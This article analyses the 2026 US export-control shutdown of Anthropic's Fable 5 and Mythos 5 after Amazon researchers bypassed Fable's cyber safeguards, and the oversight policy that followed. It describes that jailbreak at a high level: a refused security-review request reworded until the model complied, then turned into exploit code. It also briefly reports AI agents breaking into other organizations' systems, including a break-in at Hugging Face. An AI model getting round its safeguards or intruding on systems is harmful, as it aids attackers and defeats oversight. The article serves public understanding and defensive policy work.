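In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models. Less than four months later, other officials decided that the safeguards on its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were too weak, and used export law to take both off the market. The public could not use Fable 5 for 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

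### From launch to shutdown in four days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its safety depended on filters that block requests for help with hacking.

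| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
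| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | Lutnick clears Mythos 5 for a list of American organizations |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The warning reached Bessent partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else, and that they sent him to Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

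*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the events of that Friday. In the morning, Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Officials complained that they could not reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. He then joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that removed all of Fable's safeguards.

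The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm, and the letter arrived almost three hours later. This delay somewhat supports officials' claim that the order was a last resort. But 90 minutes was far too short for Anthropic to train and test a new filter, so in practice officials were demanding that it withdraw the models.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review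 but helped when the researchers reworded it. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic confirmed that Fable had found a number of flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave other models the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

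Moussouris reached a similar conclusion and thought the researchers had asked only for work that defenders do every day. She has relevant expertise and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and she had read it at Anthropic's invitation. More than 40 security specialists, later more than 80, signed an open letter against the order. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report when they signed, so the letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models but weak evidence about the bypass.

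Anthropic also played down the exploit. On 12 June it mentioned only minor, already known flaws, and it later described the whole episode as routine defensive work. But Anthropic lists writing exploits among the things Fable's filters should stop. The bypass therefore produced at least one kind of output the company had meant to block, even if that particular exploit gave attackers nothing new.

The most important question was whether the same method could unlock the abilities that made Mythos unusual, such as finding flaws nobody knew about and combining several of them into an attack. A test on known and planted flaws cannot answer that. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. The company had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and thinks Amazon's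 method did not get beyond it.

### The government's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI chief, gave the government's version in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He added that Anthropic had always said safety must come first, but had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

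Other officials complained about the company's attitude. One source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that if it had fixed the fault or paused access, "this would have never happened". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, who described the company's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem, and said it had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it.

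These accounts differ less than they seem to. Amodei argued that the finding was minor, and officials who had asked for action could easily have taken that as a refusal. But nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic could have paused Fable on Friday afternoon and chose not to.

The two sides also disagree about the launch. Officials said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order of 2 June on testing new models. A source at Anthropic said the company had received explicit approval to release Fable, but an earlier report said only that it had notified the government several times and that officials had not objected. The testing process described in the order did not yet exist (The Decoder, *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, 2026), so Anthropic could not have followed it, though it could have waited for it before releasing the model.

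### Earlier worries about Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls on Mythos before Fable launched on 9 June, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos, and officials had approved it. The company then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. It took several days to name them, and during that delay the administration began to consider export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (2026).

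One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, an investor in Anthropic, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this access. But sources told WIRED that officials only asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, that Anthropic did so at once, and that nobody threatened export controls at the time (*The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*).

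Albergotti reported a more serious suspicion, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The source did not explain how the White House knew this or identify the group. Anthropic said officials never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

The concern about foreign access would explain why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable. Amazon's report does not explain this, because the researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable, while Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to organizations Anthropic had chosen. A bypass of Fable's filters was not much of a reason to take Mythos away from American companies that were repairing their software. If officials were worried about who held Mythos, they could have told Anthropic to remove particular organizations, as they had just done with SK Telecom. Losing track of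 about 50 recipients was still a legitimate reason for concern.

### "Is informed" letters

Governments usually impose export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, can act faster by writing privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but the breadth of the letter to Anthropic is unprecedented.

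Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason for the restrictions but warned of civil and criminal penalties. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) examined the two legal provisions he had cited. The first concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including allies, and did not say what intelligence use the models might have. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

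Because the deemed export rule also covers disclosures inside the United States, the order applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The encryption rules of the 1990s also affected Americans, most of whom ended up with the weak version of Netscape's browser, but that was a side effect of keeping strong encryption from foreigners. In 2026, officials used a law about foreigners in order to shut the models down completely.

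### Whether remote use is an export

The letter's legal weakness is that customers receive only the model's answers, never the model. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who can reach them.
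- The answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use something that is already controlled, such as tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all answers, however, would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually stopped. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not go that far.

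Rozenshtein concluded three days after the order, before the letter was public, that the order's legal basis was at least plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical. To be a deemed export, a disclosure has to "release" technology, and a Fable customer sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that merely being able to access technology is not one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

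The government's best reply is that a model can be copied through distillation, in which someone asks it a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, to something like the original source code. Programmers can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The essay therefore argues that a chatbot's answers should not count as a release just because they can be used for distillation.

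The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation can transfer some of the ability that worries the government, and a judge might give officials more leeway on national security. Still, the essay seems right that the existing rule does not fit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

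On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to identify its legal authority and explain how it evaluated models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable is informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied at once and negotiated rather than sued, which was much quicker but left the government's interpretation of the law in place.

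### Who tested the models, and when

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. At the launch, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

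Amazon's reason for running its own test is less clear. A person familiar with its discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a government request for feedback. This account and the story of the chance remark could both be true, since officials may have asked for opinions on Fable in general before Jassy raised the bypass on another call. But if officials did ask, Amazon was less of an informer than it first appeared, and the government was already looking for problems.

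Before sending the letter, officials also showed Amazon's findings to the NSA on Friday and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. They had proof that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not deny, but the dispute was about how much it unlocked. Another official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests "once it became apparent" that the issue needed attention, but the account does not include the results or make clear whether the tests came before the order.

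After the shutdown, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The US official said Anthropic arrived believing it had solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, told it that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads approved them one by one. The Pentagon and the NSA were the last to be persuaded, in late June, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

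Anthropic gives a more flattering account, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because a filter can work very well overall and still fail against one known method. If CAISI's researchers did think that highly of the original safeguards, their view considerably weakens the case for the shutdown, but the public has learned of that view through Anthropic.

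### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The clearance included foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. In a letter of 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

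*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the second letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also said publicly that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for government research.

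Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He did not say which changes would count, and he gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic was therefore still in a weaker position than before 12 June, when no official had yet shown that a letter could take its products offline within hours.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI model that screens requests to the larger one. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which can answer instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could already find the same flaws.

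The new filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, because a programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker looking for one often ask for similar things. Moussouris had warned that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. The settlement partly supports this warning, although Anthropic hopes to reduce the false alarms over time.

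### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials and the company had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was, so "narrow" and "cyber weapon" could describe the same finding. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and combines the scores. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members.

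| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other public models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

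If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the combined score sets a minimum rating, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the zero rating with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but one that does so today rates zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

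On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also rate zero. Officials might well disagree, but they would have to name something Fable did that other models could not, and anyone with access to those models could check the claim. The two sides could have had a much more useful argument on 12 June if they had had such a scale.

But the scale compares a model with whatever else is available, so a given ability scores lower as rival models improve, even if attackers are using it to do more damage. If every company measures itself against the others, dangerous abilities could spread through the industry without any jailbreak getting a high rating. The scale can show whether withdrawing one model would help, but not whether the whole market has become too dangerous.

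### Harm to defenders, foreign staff and allies

Security teams lost access to the models while companies in Glasswing were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers acquired similar models. The signatories of the open letter, quoted by Axios (2026), complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers lost much less because they could still use foreign models, published weights and older American systems. The head of the security company ThreatLocker told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model, unaffected by the order, to "completely ransomware a machine".

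Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the models, which many of them needed for their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees might have included some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. A lasting control of this kind would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

The effect on allied governments was mostly political. South Korean organizations lost Mythos about ten days after joining Glasswing but had not yet begun to use it in practice, according to SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. When Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic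 was still negotiating to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thinks the damage to trust will last because businesses now know that a leading American model can disappear overnight. Many began to consider models with published weights, the best of which are Chinese. Users can remove those models' safeguards, so if enough customers switch, the order will have made dangerous requests harder to block. That would be much worse than 18 days without Fable, but talk of switching in the first weeks is not good evidence of how many customers will switch.

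The order may also make companies less willing to report faults. Amazon reported one, and the government shut down a product in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials about their models.

### Overreaction, caution or punishment

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Most critics thought officials had overreacted to a minor finding. If other public models could do everything in Amazon's report, removing Fable protected almost nobody. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that GPT-5.5 could match the results. The government could have run the same comparison within hours, before it sent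 the letter.

Defenders of the order can say that this comparison was flawed because Fable had Mythos's abilities behind its filters and GPT-5.5 did not. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. One successful bypass within three days of the launch was also a reason to suspect that there were others, perhaps more serious. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, presents this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), where the cautious course is to stop access first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days, and a pause would have been more disruptive with every week that passed.

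This is a good argument for a pause of a few days while the NSA and CAISI tested whether the method reached Fable's strongest abilities. Officials were right to ask for one, and Anthropic was probably unwise to refuse. It is a much weaker argument for the order they issued, which had no end date, stated no reasons and set no test that Anthropic could pass. The order also took Mythos away from American companies that were using it for defence. By the definitions in the earlier cases, the order was reactive, because officials acted before they knew how much the bypass unlocked. It was probably also an overreaction, though a less extreme one than critics claimed, because the abilities that the filters blocked were dangerous.

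The suspicion that the order targeted Anthropic for political reasons rests on its narrow scope and on the company's history with the administration. The order applied only to Anthropic, while rivals kept selling models that could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering and called it "woke", and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved him right to have expelled the company. One official called an expert who defended Anthropic a "radical Democrat".

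Considerable evidence suggests that officials did not plan to punish Anthropic. The warning came from one of the company's largest investors. Bessent, who acted on it, had earlier helped repair relations between Anthropic and the White House. The NSA's concern about Mythos predated the jailbreak and had a specific cause, the 50 extra organizations. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, and in the same month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, as Sobhan reported. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to do either.

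Distrust seems to explain the order better than revenge does. Officials who already thought Anthropic had concealed who was using Mythos were unlikely to believe Amodei when he told them a jailbreak was minor, and they gave him very little time to prove it. Some also wanted deference. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

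## From emergency orders to negotiated review, June to December 2026

Ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, President Trump had signed an order for a less drastic procedure, in which developers would let officials test powerful models before release. In the following months, officials negotiated with OpenAI over one model, finished a testing framework without publishing it, and obtained safety promises that are not legally binding. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

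### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, who would be able to:

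- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was unremarkable at breaking into computers but could help someone make a biological weapon. The 30-day limit also protects companies less than it seems to, because it applies only until the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long everyone else may then have to wait.

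Trump had postponed an earlier version of the order in May. That draft allowed officials up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter window as the industry's "latest victory". The final text put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave the Commerce Department, which houses the testing body CAISI, only a consulting role.

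The order gives officials no power to block a release. Its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, and nobody can go to court to enforce any part of the order. If testers found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, they could only ask the company to wait under the order. But the order preserves every power agencies already hold by law, including the export controls Lutnick used on 12 June.

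### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 model to officials for about a month before launching it in late June, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model's strongest version, Sol, had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws. In OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

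Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

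The preview opened on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to have so few partners or a check on each customer. It publicly described the process in milder terms than Altman did, saying that it shared names with the government and received feedback.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, citing a source, that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) attributed the clearance to the Commerce Department, which the order had given only a minor role. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

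### How voluntary the delay was

OpenAI described the limited release as voluntary. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This was formally correct, because OpenAI had received a request, not a legal order.

The circumstances cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 24 June, after OpenAI had explained its plan to senior officials, Lutnick spoke to Altman and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed. Twelve days earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Fable offline, and it was still unavailable to the public when the two men spoke. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that OpenAI had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A sudden ban on its main product would probably have worried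 investors. The Information, which broke the story, described government-requested delays as a "new normal" after the confrontation with Anthropic.

OpenAI had motives other than fear. It had begun working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, and Altman told staff that a limited preview was the quickest way to a wide launch. The early demonstrations were therefore probably voluntary. The approval of individual customers was voluntary only in that OpenAI could have refused and risked a response from Lutnick. OpenAI accepted the arrangement in its launch announcement but said it should not become the "long-term default" because it kept new tools from businesses, security specialists and foreign partners.

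### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework on 3 August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported, and presented it to the leading companies the next day. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Public knowledge of the rulebook comes mostly from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to models that are closed (meaning the developer keeps the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not defined "state of the art" or "a risk to national security". Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review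 it in a high-security setting. During that time, the company's employees have only limited access to the model.

Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The gap also matters for security, because US officials are very worried about open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and a review that depends on the developer's invitation was never likely to cover them.

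Because the framework is secret, outsiders have little way of knowing how officials handled the models that followed GPT-5.6, or whether they asked for changes. In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The public has no way to know whether the company's own tests led it to stop, which would be encouraging, or whether the government's testers found the problem, which would be the best available evidence that the new reviews work.

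### The White House Accord

By September several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI, had called for stronger government oversight after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. But Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

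Two weeks later Trump invited the executives to the White House. On 29 September he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The heads of Microsoft and other large technology companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding". It has four layers of control, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

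| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, during training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
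| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers a model's whole life, including training, whereas the June order covered only the weeks before release. The accord also covers biological and chemical dangers, which the order's hacking test leaves out.

The pact is much weaker as a commitment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments compared it with the agreements that committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact states that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies did promise outright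 to meet regularly to develop standards.

The auditors are the most promising part, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, require anyone to publish the results or specify what a board must do about a serious finding. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the companies have no common testing method. The December dates help somewhat, since from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But their order is odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check.

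### What Congress proposed

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security.

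Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee responsible, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, but he said that Congress should not legislate hastily. Cruz was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with senators from both parties. His worry about unchecked officials was reasonable after what had happened to Anthropic, but the arrangement he left in place gives officials more freedom than Warner's bill would have, because no statute defines what they may demand.

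Support for compulsory testing crosses party lines. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited national security in calling for mandatory tests before release. OpenAI had proposed mandatory review in June, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put oversight in a civilian agency. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, said it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

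None of this had become law by early December. Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. The proposals include mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" that lets a company stop its own systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. Warner had said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," which is how drug and securities law both developed.

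### A lawsuit, a chip rule and a British proposal

California responded to AI dangers by a more familiar means, suing OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In September, a legal nonprofit had already sued the company over the same incident.

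A lawsuit can only come after the harm, and it may take years. But California has to prove its case with evidence, and OpenAI can answer the charges and appeal. Anthropic could do neither on the afternoon of 12 June. The suit also concerns OpenAI's conduct while testing a model, which the June order would not have covered because it dealt with whether a finished model was safe to sell.

Three days after California sued, the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. In June the department had written privately to Anthropic, but this time it published a rule that covers every company in the same position. The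 rule does nothing about the safety of American models, but it may slow their Chinese rivals considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI on 30 November. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter. An international agreement could cover developers that the US government cannot bring into talks, but several generations of models may be released before countries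 agree on one.

### The case for negotiated review

Negotiation was fast. Officials and OpenAI settled the release of GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its preview, whereas California took almost two years to get from SB 1047, which its governor vetoed, to a law in force. Negotiation was also much less disruptive than the June order. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet, so delaying its release didn't break anything customers already used.

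Review before release also lets specialists examine how much a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, a question officials could not answer about Fable. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Government staff can also test models in classified settings, using knowledge of real attacks that a company may not have. A company can share its secrets more freely there than in a public hearing.

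Finally, officials can change an informal procedure as soon as the technology changes. National Law Review makes this argument for the accord's audits, which require companies to show that their controls work but don't prescribe the technical details. A compute threshold that legislators fixed in 2023 is probably harder to change.

### The case against it

The same freedom lets officials treat each company as they like. Dean Ball has argued, according to Roytburg and Nolan, that the country has had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden rules that Trump cancelled. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, also objected, saying that a rulebook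 known only to technology companies cannot protect the public.

Officials have one good reason for secrecy. If they published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn from them. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not the definition of a covered model, which agencies have to agree, or what happens when they disagree.

Neither companies nor customers can appeal a decision they think is wrong. The first 20 partners got access to Sol almost two weeks before their competitors, and businesses that officials left off the list could not find out why. No evidence has emerged that officials favoured political allies, but without published criteria, outsiders could not detect it if they did. Smaller developers have a related worry, because only a handful of firms attended when officials explained the framework.

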